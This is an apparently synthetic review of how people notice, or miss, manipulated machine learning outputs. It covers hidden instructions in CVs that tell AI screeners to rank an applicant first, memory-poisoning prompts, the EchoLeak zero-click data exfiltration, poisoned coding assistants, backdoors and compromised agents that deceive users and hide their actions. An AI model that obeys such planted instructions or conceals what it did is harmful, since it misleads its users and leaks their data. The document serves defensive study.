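# Human factors and trust in defending against manipulated machine learning outputs

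## How does a manipulated output come to harm someone?

People use machine learning systems to sort job applications, read medical scans, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks such as sending email. A manipulated output is a prediction, answer, explanation or proposed action that an attacker has influenced through the model's inputs, training data, retrieved content, tools or display. Often it does no harm until a person believes it and acts on it. Human factors researchers study how people's perception, knowledge and habits affect the systems they work with, including when people notice manipulated outputs, when they go along with them, and what would make them check.

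Security research has mostly ignored that person. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, filtered a list of 9,275 papers on attacks against machine learning and found nine that dealt seriously with the human side. The automated filter will have missed some, but it would have to have missed a great many to change that conclusion.

### One CV from start to finish

Suppose ten people apply for an IT support job, and one has little to recommend him beyond the minimum experience. At the bottom of his CV he adds a line telling any AI system to rate him above all other applicants, in white text so that a person won't see it. The company's hiring assistant runs on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate more. It processes the text in the file regardless of colour, and it cannot reliably tell the employer's instructions from the applicant's. It ranks him first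 and describes him as a strong fit. The manager sees nothing unusual in the CV and invites him to an interview, while a better-qualified applicant is rejected and never learns why.

That story is invented, but evidence supports each step. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a syndicated New York Times article, describes a British recruiter, Louis Taylor, who found a line addressed to ChatGPT at the bottom of an engineer's CV. He saw it only because he had changed all the text to black.

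In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over 196,682 real CVs from the recruiting company hireEZ and flagged about 1% for hidden content meant to sway the screening. They call that a lower bound, although they estimate that roughly one flag in seven was wrong. In the longer of their two datasets, the rate peaked at about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Companies have also given estimates. ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm, told The Independent that it finds hidden text in about 10% of the CVs it scans with its newest AI system, while the hiring platform Greenhouse put the figure at 1%.

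A command added to a CV can change how a language model ranks it. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank pools of ten synthetic CVs for an IT support job. When all ten candidates were equally qualified, one command to rank its author first raised that candidate by 4.1 places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2 and by 2.4 places with GPT-4o-mini. In a mixed pool, where half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five, the same command raised a weaker candidate by 6.5 places with DeepSeek. The advantage shrank as more applicants used the command, and with DeepSeek it had almost vanished when eight in ten did so. Neither model is among today's strongest, and the experiment covered one job and one prompt. Recruiters quoted in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms*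 say that these tricks sway neither the hiring software nor the people using it. The experiment's results and the recruiters' claims could both be true of different systems.

The evidence is thinnest for the manager's step. Baxi and colleagues' study ended with the ranking and did not model human review. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, cites an experiment in which people who received hiring recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. Nobody attacked that system, so the result is only indirect evidence here, but the manager is in much the same position, receiving a confident ranking without seeing the reason behind it.

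### Four routes to the output

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*, a 2019 perspective by Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi, cites two early demonstrations. In one, an image classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle a rifle. In the other, specially made eyeglasses led a recognition system to misidentify the wearer.

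Data poisoning means planting harmful material in the data a model trains on or retrieves from. In one older experiment that Taddeo and colleagues cite, adding 8% erroneous data to a drug dosage system changed half the patients' doses by about 75%. A poisoned model can also carry a backdoor, a learned association that stays inactive until a trigger appears. Researchers once trained an image model to classify any stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. The model behaved normally when the sticker was absent.

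In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a language model reads on a user's behalf, like the white line on the CV. *ResumeShield* (2026) points out that the CV is an unusually clean case because the attacker controls a whole document that a person may also open and inspect. More than 90% of the hidden content Zhang and colleagues found contained no instructions, only invisible lists of skills or invented experience. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019 to fool keyword searches. It still manipulates the output that reaches the manager, even though it injects no instructions.

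Many systems show an explanation next to the answer, such as a highlighted region on a scan or a paragraph on why a candidate fits. An attacker can try to manipulate the explanation too, so that a wrong answer comes with a plausible reason. Anyone who checks the answer by reading that explanation is then relying on evidence the attacker has also shaped.

### Trust is a belief, reliance is an act

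Trust, in the sense most experiments use, is a person's belief that a system will perform well. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with an output, which may be to follow it, check it or reject it. (Taddeo and colleagues draw the line elsewhere. For them trust means delegating a task with little or no control over how it is done, and reliance means delegating it while keeping some control. They argue that AI in security deserves only the second.)

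How much people trust a model can differ from how much they rely on it. A manager may think her AI hiring assistant is mediocre, and say so on any questionnaire, but still rely on it almost entirely. With three hundred applications and one afternoon to review them, she invites the top five applicants on its list. A surgeon may be convinced that a model is excellent but still read every scan himself because a mistake could kill someone.

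Fan and colleagues collect findings on what drives this gap. People with high confidence in their own judgement defer less, and people under tight deadlines defer more. Some studies report that people are more willing to use AI when errors have serious consequences, while others report that people keep extremely risky decisions to themselves. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor guide to how much damage an attack would do, and estimating that damage requires observing what people do.

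Overreliance is following an output that is wrong. Automation bias, one of its causes, is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. The obvious remedy is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand. But reliability in a single case is hard to judge. The manager may know that the assistant is right nine times in ten and still have no idea whether it is right this time.

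To find out, she has to check, which takes time and effort. She also needs independent evidence, meaning information about the right answer that the attacker has not influenced. Rereading the CV does not help much if its author also invented the visible part, but calling his last employer might.

### What the damage depends on

Fan and colleagues write that an attack which fools the model is only halfway to success. A simple formula covers the other half:

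*expected harm = chance that the attack changes the output × chance that the person acts on it × chance that nobody reverses the act × loss*

Each chance is conditional on the step before it having happened. In an invented example, the hidden line changes the recommendation 60% of the time, the manager acts on a changed recommendation 90% of the time, the interview fails to expose the candidate half the time, and a bad hire costs $20,000. One attempt then costs the company an average of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × $20,000, or $5,400. Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the average cost, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest one to halve. The $5,400 excludes the loss to the better candidate, which the company does not bear.

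Technical defences, such as detection, access limits, isolation and robust training, don't depend on a person's judgement. They mostly lower the first term, and some limit the loss. Human-facing defences, such as interface design, warnings and user training, change what people see, know or do, and mostly lower the second and third terms. For an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, the usual human-facing defence is the approval prompt, which requires a person to allow or refuse an action the agent proposes. A known weakness is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as the prompts repeat.

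Telling the manager to distrust everything would be a poor defense because most outputs are correct, and rejecting a correct one also costs money. Say the assistant makes 1,000 recommendations a year, attackers target 10 of them, and every recommendation they don't change is correct. Rejecting a correct recommendation costs $100 in work redone by hand. A quick check costs $10 per recommendation. It lowers the chance that the manager acts on a manipulated recommendation from 90% to 30%, but it also leads her to reject 5% of the correct ones by mistake.

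| Policy | Loss from attacks | Correct recommendations rejected | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the assistant | $54,000 | $0 | $0 | $54,000 |
| Reject everything | $0 | $99,400 | $0 | $99,400 |
| Check each one | $18,000 | about $5,000 | $10,000 | about $33,000 |

Rejecting every recommendation stops every attack but is the most expensive policy in the table. This would change if attackers targeted 20 recommendations a year, because following the assistant would then cost $108,000, slightly more than rejecting everything. How much suspicion makes sense depends on how often attacks happen and what they cost, and most organisations have only a rough idea of either.

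A check can fail by letting a manipulated output through (a miss) or by stopping a correct one (a false alarm). In the example, the manager misses 30% of the manipulated recommendations, and about twelve of every thirteen she rejects are correct. This happens because attacks are rare, not because she is careless. When there are few attacks to catch, even a small rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than caught attacks.

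Automated detectors have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 CVs, of which 100 contained hidden injections. DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100 but also flagged more than 9,000 honest applicants. PromptArmor raised few false alarms but missed 93 of the injections. Each looks good if only one kind of error is counted, but neither would be much use to a recruiter. False alarms can also help an attacker, since some attacks aim to make people give up on a system that works.

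### Why an attack is not just another mistake

Models make mistakes even when no one is attacking them, and people who work with a model long enough learn roughly where it goes wrong. An attacker can make that knowledge unreliable by choosing which case the model gets wrong, when it does so, and what the error looks like.

Manipulation causes errors where someone benefits from them. In experiments by Baxi and colleagues, a single command moved the candidate who wrote it furthest up the list when he was one of the weaker ones, who also have the most reason to try it. Unlike these errors, ordinary ones are not concentrated where they do the most damage.

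An attacker can wait to act until nobody is checking the outputs closely. Fan and colleagues argue that a run of accurate outputs leads people to relax their checks, so that one large error can then pass unnoticed, while frequent attacks get noticed and people stop using the system. In their simulation, more attacks did not always do more damage, and well-timed attacks did more damage with fewer attempts. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it on human subjects. A good track record is also weaker evidence that a model is safe than it looks, because a model with a backdoor can perform well until someone uses the trigger.

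Ordinary errors are sometimes absurd enough to warn people that something is wrong, but an attacker can aim for a wrong output that looks normal. Studies suggest that people notice such outputs less often than one would hope. Taddeo and colleagues add that a skilful attack may change the output too little for anyone to see but enough for the attacker's purpose.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

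In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections on the public web. Its researchers searched for typical phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that takes a monthly snapshot of two to three billion pages. They had Google's Gemini model classify the matches and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The real attempts included pranks, notes meant to improve AI summaries, text promoting one business over its rivals, and traps to keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete the user's files, though Google thought the deletion attempt it examined was unlikely to work.

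The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no count, so the growth may be from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media. Based on what its researchers saw, Google believes attackers are still experimenting, and it predicts that both the scale and skill of attacks will grow.

Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts that tried to plant a lasting preference in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies, all real businesses, including a security vendor. The prompts were usually attached to a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking it opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, which also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools make such buttons easy to add.

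In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks a button like this on a blog. Weeks later she asks her assistant to compare cloud providers and signs a contract worth millions with the one it recommends. The researchers counted attempts but did not measure whether anyone bought anything as a result, and whether a prompt worked varied by assistant and over time. The example still contains every term of the harm formula. The finance chief could ask for other quotes before signing, and she could find and delete the planted memory in the assistant's stored memories if it occurred to her to look.

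In other attacks the person has no such chance. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. An outsider only had to send the employee one email that looked like normal business but contained hidden instructions. When she later asked Copilot an ordinary question, those instructions could cause confidential data to leave the company as the answer appeared on her screen. She did not have to click or approve anything, and the answer gave no sign that an outside email had shaped it. Goldman (2025), in Fortune, described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE lists the flaw's severity as 9.3, or critical (*CVE-2025-32711*, 2025).

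In the formula, the chance that the person acts is 1, because the attack needs no decision from her. The chance that nobody reverses the act is also 1, because nobody can call back data that has left. A warning would have come too late, and training could not have shown her which ordinary question not to ask, so only a technical defence could help. Aim Security, which found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and according to The Decoder the full repair took five months. Microsoft says that no customers were affected. It made the repair on its own servers, so users did not have to do anything.

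## How often do people notice that an output has been manipulated?

EchoLeak gave its victim nothing to notice, but many other attacks produce visible output, such as a ranking or a price, that someone might find odd. The most direct evidence on how often people notice comes from an experiment published in February 2026, in which 303 people worked with AI agents that the researchers had compromised in advance. The researchers call the threat agent-mediated deception, in which an attacker subverts an agent that then misleads its user. Their test platform is HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory).

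### Nine tasks, each with something wrong

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Nine in ten had a university degree, four in ten worked in IT, and half used language models every day. Before starting, 76% said they often double-checked what AI systems produce. Each participant got a role and a goal, such as a project manager who has to choose the best candidate, and completed three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. Nobody told them beforehand that the agents were compromised.

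| The agent's task | Source of the manipulation | What it led to |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Hidden text in a job advert | Letters that spell "University" as "Universität" |
| Pick the best job candidate | Hidden layer in one CV | Inflated praise for that candidate |
| Write a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire | A dangerously high score for a patient who is not severely depressed |
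| Assess a programmer's code | Instructions in the code's comments | A flawed assessment |
| Answer a question from the web | Instructions in the top search result | Invented citations |
| Recommend a software package | A false guide among the agent's documents | A malicious package |
| Book an appointment, then a flight | Information carried over between the two | Heart surgery mentioned in the flight booking |
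| Handle email | Instructions in one email | Private data sent out, and the messages deleted |
| Compare ride prices | Instructions in one tool's description | $10 added to a competitor's fare |

Each participant received one of three types of warning. Some saw a disclaimer once, at the start. Others saw a small icon and a warning beside every response. The rest saw a dialog box that interrupted their work when the agent produced a suspicious output, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing.

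A questionnaire then asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. The researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Participants counted as having identified the attack only if they also correctly described how it worked. With the disclaimer, people noticed something 8.6% of the time and identified the attack 2.7% of the time. The noticing rate rose to 20.0% with the constant reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert.

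### What the percentages count

The HAT-Lab paper presents the 8.6% as a share of participants, which cannot be right. Its tables put 183 people in the disclaimer group, and 8.6% of 183 is 15.7 people. The arithmetic does work if each person counts three times, once per task:

| Warning | People | Tasks | Tasks where the participant noticed something | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time disclaimer | 183 | 549 | 47 | 8.6% |
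| Constant reminder | 60 | 180 | 36 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 180 | 45 | 25.0% |

The task counts are reconstructed, but the results for smaller groups support them. With the disclaimer, IT specialists noticed something in 6.8% of tasks and everyone else in 9.6%. Those rates correspond to 14 of 207 tasks and 33 of 342, which add up to the same total of 47.

A person has an 8.6% chance of noticing a particular attack, which is the relevant figure for the risk of a single attempt. Across all three warnings, however, the researchers counted 85 participants (28%) who noticed at least one attack.

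An attack that reaches many employees gives many people a chance to catch it. If twenty people each have an independent 8.6% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is above 80%. This estimate is optimistic, because some manipulations are hard for everybody to see and a person who answers "unsure" on a questionnaire may never report anything at work. Even so, an attacker who targets one hiring manager is much less likely to be caught than one who targets the whole department.

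The reported group sizes also conflict. According to the paper's text, random assignment produced balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60, and only those sizes fit the percentages. The paper does not explain the difference. Random assignment with equal odds would almost never produce such an uneven split. The researchers may have planned unequal groups or run the conditions at different times. If they ran them at different times, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

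With that caveat, the rise from 8.6% to 20.0% is probably too large to be due to chance. The rise from 20.0% to 25.0% could easily be chance, since it amounts to nine tasks out of 180, the equivalent of three more people noticing all their attacks. The experiment therefore does not show that interrupting people helps them notice more attacks than constantly reminding them does.

The interrupting alert also had an advantage over a real product, because the researchers had planted the manipulations themselves and knew where to expect suspicious outputs. A real product would need a detector to decide when to show the alert. Of the CV detectors described earlier, one missed most of the injections and another flagged most of the honest applicants. An approval prompt that appears only for risky actions has the same problem, since it depends on detecting which actions are risky.

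Even with this advantage, the result is poor. If the alert appeared for every attack, then in three out of four tasks people acknowledged an alert box that had stopped their work, yet afterwards reported nothing odd.

The alert helped much more on some tasks than on others. The share of people who noticed the manipulation rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert for cover letters, and from 9.8% to 50% for web search. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for ride prices and from 9.3% to 15% for email. The counts are small (15% is about three people out of twenty), but the gaps between tasks are wide. The researchers attribute these gaps to verification cost, the time and effort a person needs to check an output. A person can confirm a strange spelling in a second but has to look up the competitor's price to confirm that a fare is inflated.

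That explanation works for the fares. The explanation for email is simpler. The agent had deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply, so a person couldn't check them.

Attackers have good reason to hide manipulation from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a competition in which an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it in its final response. In one example, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary, and gives the user a normal-looking account of the inbox. It makes little sense to ask how often people would notice this from the summary alone, because nothing in it looks wrong.

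HAT-Lab also had no baseline group working with honest agents. Some people will answer "unsure" about a good cover letter, particularly when they have just been asked whether anything was questionable, so some of the 8.6% may have been vaguely uneasy for reasons unrelated to the attack.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compares a neutral agent with two agents built to steer people's decisions. Participants weren't asked about hidden motives, but some brought them up. In financial decisions, 0% of those with the neutral agent mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% and 28.9% of those with the manipulative agents. In emotional matters, the figures were 2.5%, 8.1% and 9.7%, and these differences could be due to chance.

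More than three quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative agent called it helpful. No outsider had hijacked these agents, so this is only indirect evidence of how often people notice manipulated outputs. It suggests that people rarely suspect an honest agent unless prompted, and that most fail to notice a dishonest one.

### Do experts do worse?

The HAT-Lab paper claims that people with advanced IT or coding skills are easier to fool than everyone else, which it calls the "Expert's Paradox". Its explanation is that experts judge the quality of an agent's output but trust the process that produced it. This finding would be important if it held up.

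Under one of the three warnings, IT specialists noticed the manipulation in 14 of 207 tasks, and other participants noticed it in 33 of 342. A gap of that size arises by chance quite often. The specialists also did slightly worse under the other two warnings, but the gap could still be due to chance when all three groups are pooled. In the software package task, the specialists noticed 0.0% of the manipulations and the others 8.1%, but these percentages are consistent with only 0 of 22 people and 3 of 37. The data give no reason to think that IT expertise protects people, but they don't show that it hurts either.

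The evidence for a difference by education is stronger. Participants with a master's degree or a doctorate noticed the manipulation 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for those with less education. But the researchers tested ten such factors and appear to treat each person's three tasks as independent observations, so this result also needs to be replicated before others rely on it.

The paper also describes an "Awareness-Action Gap". Participants rated the medical manipulation the most severe of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that people know when a task is risky but fail to act on that knowledge.

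The order of the questions undermines this. In the cover letter questionnaire, participants read that someone had manipulated the output before they rated how serious that was. If the medical questionnaire did the same, participants gave the 4.33 rating after learning of the attack, so it is weak evidence of what they thought during the task. The same design may have inflated the noticing rates, since participants who had just read about the attack in one task were probably more likely to answer "unsure" about the next.

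The low figure is worrying even without the paradox. The depression questionnaire has nine answers, and adding them up takes under a minute, so the effort of checking can't fully explain the figure. Only 24 of the 303 participants worked in healthcare, so most people reading the report were probably not clinicians. It is unclear whether a doctor would have added up the score, which matters more than whether a Prolific participant would.

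People who reported low trust in the agent during a task noticed something unusual 23.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for those who reported more trust. But they were asked about trust after the task, in the same questionnaire that asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Somebody who has spotted a bizarre spelling will trust the letter less, so noticing may have caused the low trust. People's confidence beforehand in their ability to spot AI errors made no measurable difference to how often they noticed something (8.0% for the confident, 8.9% for the rest).

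### How participants went wrong

The researchers identified six habits of thought in what participants wrote. The most basic is absorption in the task. People trying to finish a booking have little attention left for whether the booking agent is trustworthy, and only 24% of those shown the disclaimer recalled seeing it. Others checked the first few results, found them correct and accepted the rest. Some decided that an agent this useful was worth the risk, or that an agent this competent must also be safe. A teacher whose tasks all contained a manipulation explained that she used to think AI needed double or triple checking, "but this was just fine".

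Some participants took the warning as a reason to relax. One IT professional wrote that the alert had improved his sense of safety. Among people who missed the attacks, those who had seen the reminder or the alert often reported that their trust in AI agents had gone up. In the alert group, people who missed the attacks also rated the experience as more pleasant than those who caught one (4.59 versus 3.96 out of 5). People who see a warning and ignore it can end up worse off than if they had seen none, if they conclude that the system is protecting them.

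These quotations show that such habits exist, but not how common each one is. They also cannot show that a habit caused the failure, because people are not very good at explaining why they failed to notice something.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined dark patterns, design tricks that steer users against their own interests, in chatbot conversations. When the chatbot padded its replies but eventually answered the question correctly, some participants later said that "everything was fine". They became alert only when the padding got in the way of the answer. These were manipulative designs, not attacks, but an attacker can also give users what they asked for along with the manipulation.

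An older experiment, *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (2024), had people answer questions with hints from language models, some truthful and some manipulative. Participants trusted 459 of 1,373 manipulative hints, about a third. They did much better than participants in HAT-Lab, but judging the hint was a central part of the task, and some participants already knew the answer. When participants picked the correct answer before seeing a hint, they switched to a wrong one about 17% of the time. Of the human factors the researchers examined, only the number of truthful hints a person had already seen affected detection, and people who had seen more were worse at spotting the manipulative ones.

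In HAT-Lab's most hopeful result, over 90% of the participants who had noticed an attack under the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future. The researchers propose a "security flight simulator", in which people safely experience simulated attacks, and argue that this teaches more than abstract warnings do. That may well be true, but no group in the experiment received an ordinary lesson for comparison. The 90% figure also covers only the participants who had done best, and they were stating an intention minutes after the attack, to researchers who had just revealed the trick. Such statements are a poor guide to behaviour. At the start, 76% of all participants had said they often checked AI outputs, and most of those people then missed every attack.

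### Developers with a poisoned assistant

HAT-Lab asked people what they noticed, while experiments with programmers measure what people do by checking whether the manipulated code ends up in the finished program.

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave 30 professional developers three short programming jobs. The jobs were to encrypt social security numbers, look up students in a database, and translate a web address into its numerical form. Ten developers worked without an AI tool. Ten had a code generation tool, which writes a whole block of code from a description in English, and ten had a code completion tool, which suggests the next piece of code as the developer types.

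Both tools ran on a language model that the researchers had poisoned to suggest insecure code for these tasks. Each developer could accept up to four planted flaws, two of them in the encryption task, so each group of ten could accept up to 40.

| Group | Planted flaws accepted | Insecure results from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 33 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Code completion | 13 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
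| No tool | none offered | 16 of 38 |

(One developer without a tool did not complete the encryption job, which removes two cases.)

The database job shows why the right-hand column is needed. Nine of the ten developers with the generation tool wrote a query that would let an outsider insert commands, and all nine had taken it from the poisoned tool. But nine of the ten developers without any tool made the same mistake, so the attack hardly changed how often the flaw appeared, even though it changed the source. The attack did make a difference on the encryption job, where all ten developers with the generation tool used an insecure key, compared with four of nine without a tool.

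No group had a clean AI tool, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the poisoning from the effect of having code written for you. The model was also far weaker than today's assistants. As in HAT-Lab, expertise did not obviously help. None of the eight security specialists who had a tool used a secure key, compared with two of the twelve other developers. One specialist said he was too rushed to bother with security. Another saw the problem and tried to generate a proper random key, but he ran into errors and took the poisoned suggestion because time was short.

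A later study, *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026), found much the same with a better model, GPT-4o. Its 21 participants, mostly graduate students with formal security training, wrote code with ChatGPT. The researchers had tampered with either the ChatGPT account or the browser so that two kinds of flaw would appear in the code. Seven of the eight people with the tampered account missed both kinds, as did 10 of the 13 with the tampered browser.

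Only two of the 21 reported anything odd, and neither recognised an attack. One remarked that the ChatGPT page lacked a secure connection but submitted the flawed code anyway. The other saw unfamiliar code appear when pasting, assumed that a previous participant had left it behind, and submitted clean code. The formula for expected harm depends on whether the person acts on the output, and noticing something odd is only a rough guide to that.

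Thirteen of the 21 participants said they had rarely or never considered that an assistant's code might be malicious. Those who had considered it missed fewer flaws, a correlation that was just significant at the usual threshold. But it was the strongest of nine correlations, and in nine independent tests there is a better than one-in-three chance that at least one will reach significance by luck. The result should be tested with more people.

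*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 developers working with ordinary assistants, in which nobody had planted flaws. Only two caught security problems that the task had not pointed out, which is close to the rate for planted flaws. None mentioned security in their first request, although most said they did not fully trust AI with security, typically rating their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. Most of these sessions included no security review, so an attacker who poisoned the assistant would not have had to get past one.

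### Why delegating a task lowers suspicion

Someone who does a job herself checks the work along the way. A manager who reads ten CVs forms her own view of who is good, so a ranking with the weakest candidate on top will look wrong to her. If she gives the CVs to an agent before reading them, nearly any ranking will look reasonable, because she has no view of her own to compare it with.

Someone who has an agent read CVs could check its work by reading them all herself, but then the agent would save her no time. People who delegate therefore tend to check whether the output is what they asked for, which is quick, and not how the agent arrived at it. Attacks that work through hidden text or a tool's description leave their traces in the steps these people skip.

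The two poisoned coding tools are the nearest thing to a test of this. Developers with the completion tool mostly began by searching the web for an example, so they already knew what they wanted to write when the tool made a suggestion. They accepted 13 planted flaws. Developers with the generation tool accepted 33. They mostly began by asking the tool, then skimmed the logic and checked that the program ran. One of them completed one task securely without using the tool, explaining that if she had started with it, she would have thought its answer was the only way to go.

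Part of the difference arose because some developers pasted in a complete example from the web, so the completion tool never made its poisoned suggestion and they had nothing to reject. Still, finding an answer elsewhere first protected them, including the majority who were not thinking about security.

Stated trust would have predicted the opposite result. Before the lab study, Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people, mostly students. Of these, 51% said they often or always trusted code completion, but only 12% said the same of code generation. The comparison is loose because the survey respondents were not the developers in the lab. Still, it fits the distinction between trust and reliance, since people can be sceptical of a tool and paste in what it writes anyway.

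### What an experiment with invented stakes cannot show

Missing the attack had no real consequences for participants in HAT-Lab. They earned about €9 an hour whether or not they caught it, and the project they were hiring for was imaginary. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their developers may also have paid less attention to security because no customer would ever run the code. People might check much more carefully if their own money or patients were at stake. With real software, other people also usually review and test the code before anyone relies on it, which gives them a chance to find the flaw.

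Results could also be worse outside the laboratory. Participants knew that researchers were observing them, worked for only 40 minutes, and were asked outright whether anything had seemed unusual, which employees are not normally asked. On the other hand, researchers had given them the tool, so they could reasonably assume it worked, and this may have made them less suspicious. It is hard to say which of these effects is larger, so 8.6% should not be used in risk calculations as if it were a measured property of employees.

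Comparisons between groups in the same experiment are safer, because low stakes affect everyone in it. Participants accepted more planted flaws with code generation than with code completion, and that difference is more likely to carry over to real work than either acceptance rate.

Laboratory results probably overstate how often people notice manipulation at work, where attacks are rarer. Every HAT-Lab task contained a manipulation, so participants were always right to be suspicious. At work, a manager may see a hundred unmanipulated rankings for each manipulated one. If seeing more truthful hints made people worse at spotting manipulative ones within a single session, months of good rankings are unlikely to make the manager better at it.

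## When can a person's own evidence expose a wrong output?

Developers who had already found an answer on the web could compare a poisoned coding tool's suggestions with it. Anyone who checks a model needs something similar. She can expose a wrong output if she has independent evidence, the skill to interpret it and enough time to look. Without these she is only judging how plausible the output seems, and a careful attacker will have made it plausible. (A careless one may still slip up, as with the odd spelling in HAT-Lab's cover letters.)

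How much independent evidence she has depends mostly on what she can see.

| What the person sees | Example | What could expose a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| The original | A driver sees a stop sign that the car's model classifies as a speed limit sign | Looking at the sign |
| The same altered input as the model | A radiologist reads a scan to which malware has added a tumour | Traces of the alteration, or a test that doesn't rely on the scan |
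| Only the output | A traveller sees the fare that an AI agent reports | General knowledge, or a source outside the system |

### When the person can see the original

Many adversarial examples alter an image so slightly that a person viewing the altered file effectively sees the original. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that a radiologist should easily catch such an attack, because the model's diagnosis will not match what the scan shows.

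They did not test this, and it only works if the radiologist reads the scan herself, just as the hiring manager has to read the CVs. Even a skilled doctor may be unable to tell from the untouched original whether an output is wrong, because some models are useful for finding patterns that no doctor can see.

The argument also assumes that the alteration affects only the model. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They blurred the input to ten image models, roughly as the human eye does, and created alterations that fooled all ten at once. The main alterations changed each pixel by at most 32 levels on a 0-to-255 scale, which is visible but does not normally change what a picture seems to show.

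Thirty-eight people then saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black and white patterns, and pressed a button to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. For comparison, the researchers also turned some alterations upside down before adding them to the picture. The upside-down alterations spoiled the picture about as much as the upright ones but almost never fooled a model.

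People made more mistakes with the real alterations in the cat and dog trials. Of 35 people, 29 did worse than with clean pictures and 22 did worse than with the upside-down alterations, so part of the drop probably came from poorer image quality. Other trials showed neither animal and used slightly stronger alterations, of up to 40 levels. For example, someone might see an aeroplane, altered so that models would call it a dog, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the attacker's answer more often than chance, but this was clear only when they answered quickly.

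Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently using the same 38 people. They also ran three experiments without a time limit, each with almost 400 participants. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment, the picture might show an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck".

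When the alterations changed each pixel by at most 2 levels, people in that experiment chose the version the attack favoured 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A neural network not used to create the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. Across all the alteration sizes tested, up to 16 levels, people averaged 5 to 7 percentage points above chance.

This effect is real, but people were far from being fooled the way a model is. The experiment took away the answer people would normally give and measured which way they leaned without it, so nobody had to believe that the omelette was a cat. Participants who only had to classify a single altered picture made few errors, even at 16 levels. With the stronger alterations and unlimited time, people confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of cases, compared with 8.9% for the control pictures, though the researchers accept that the alterations may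 have hidden some useful detail.

Other researchers disagree about how similarly people and models interpret altered images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reports that people can often anticipate which label a machine will give an altered image, and suggests that people could help defend against such attacks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) finds that the agreement is weak, and that it falls almost to chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options. The dispute matters less for defence because, in either case, a person who can look at the picture for more than a moment will usually still see what it shows.

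### When the radiologist and the model see the same fake

An attacker can avoid this problem by changing the medical content of the scan. The false tumour that the model detects is then visible to the radiologist too, and a competent reading of the scan leads her to the wrong diagnosis.

*CT-GAN* (2019) presents two neural networks, one trained to add lung cancers to three-dimensional CT scans and the other to remove them. With a hospital's permission, the researchers also hid a small computer between the hospital's scanner and its network. Installing it took 30 seconds, and it let them intercept scans of a medical dummy.

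Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each diagnosed 80 scans of real patients without knowing that researchers had tampered with some of them. The researchers had added cancers to 30 scans, removed every cancer from another 30 and left 20 alone. They also ran the same scans through a screening model that had won a million-dollar competition.

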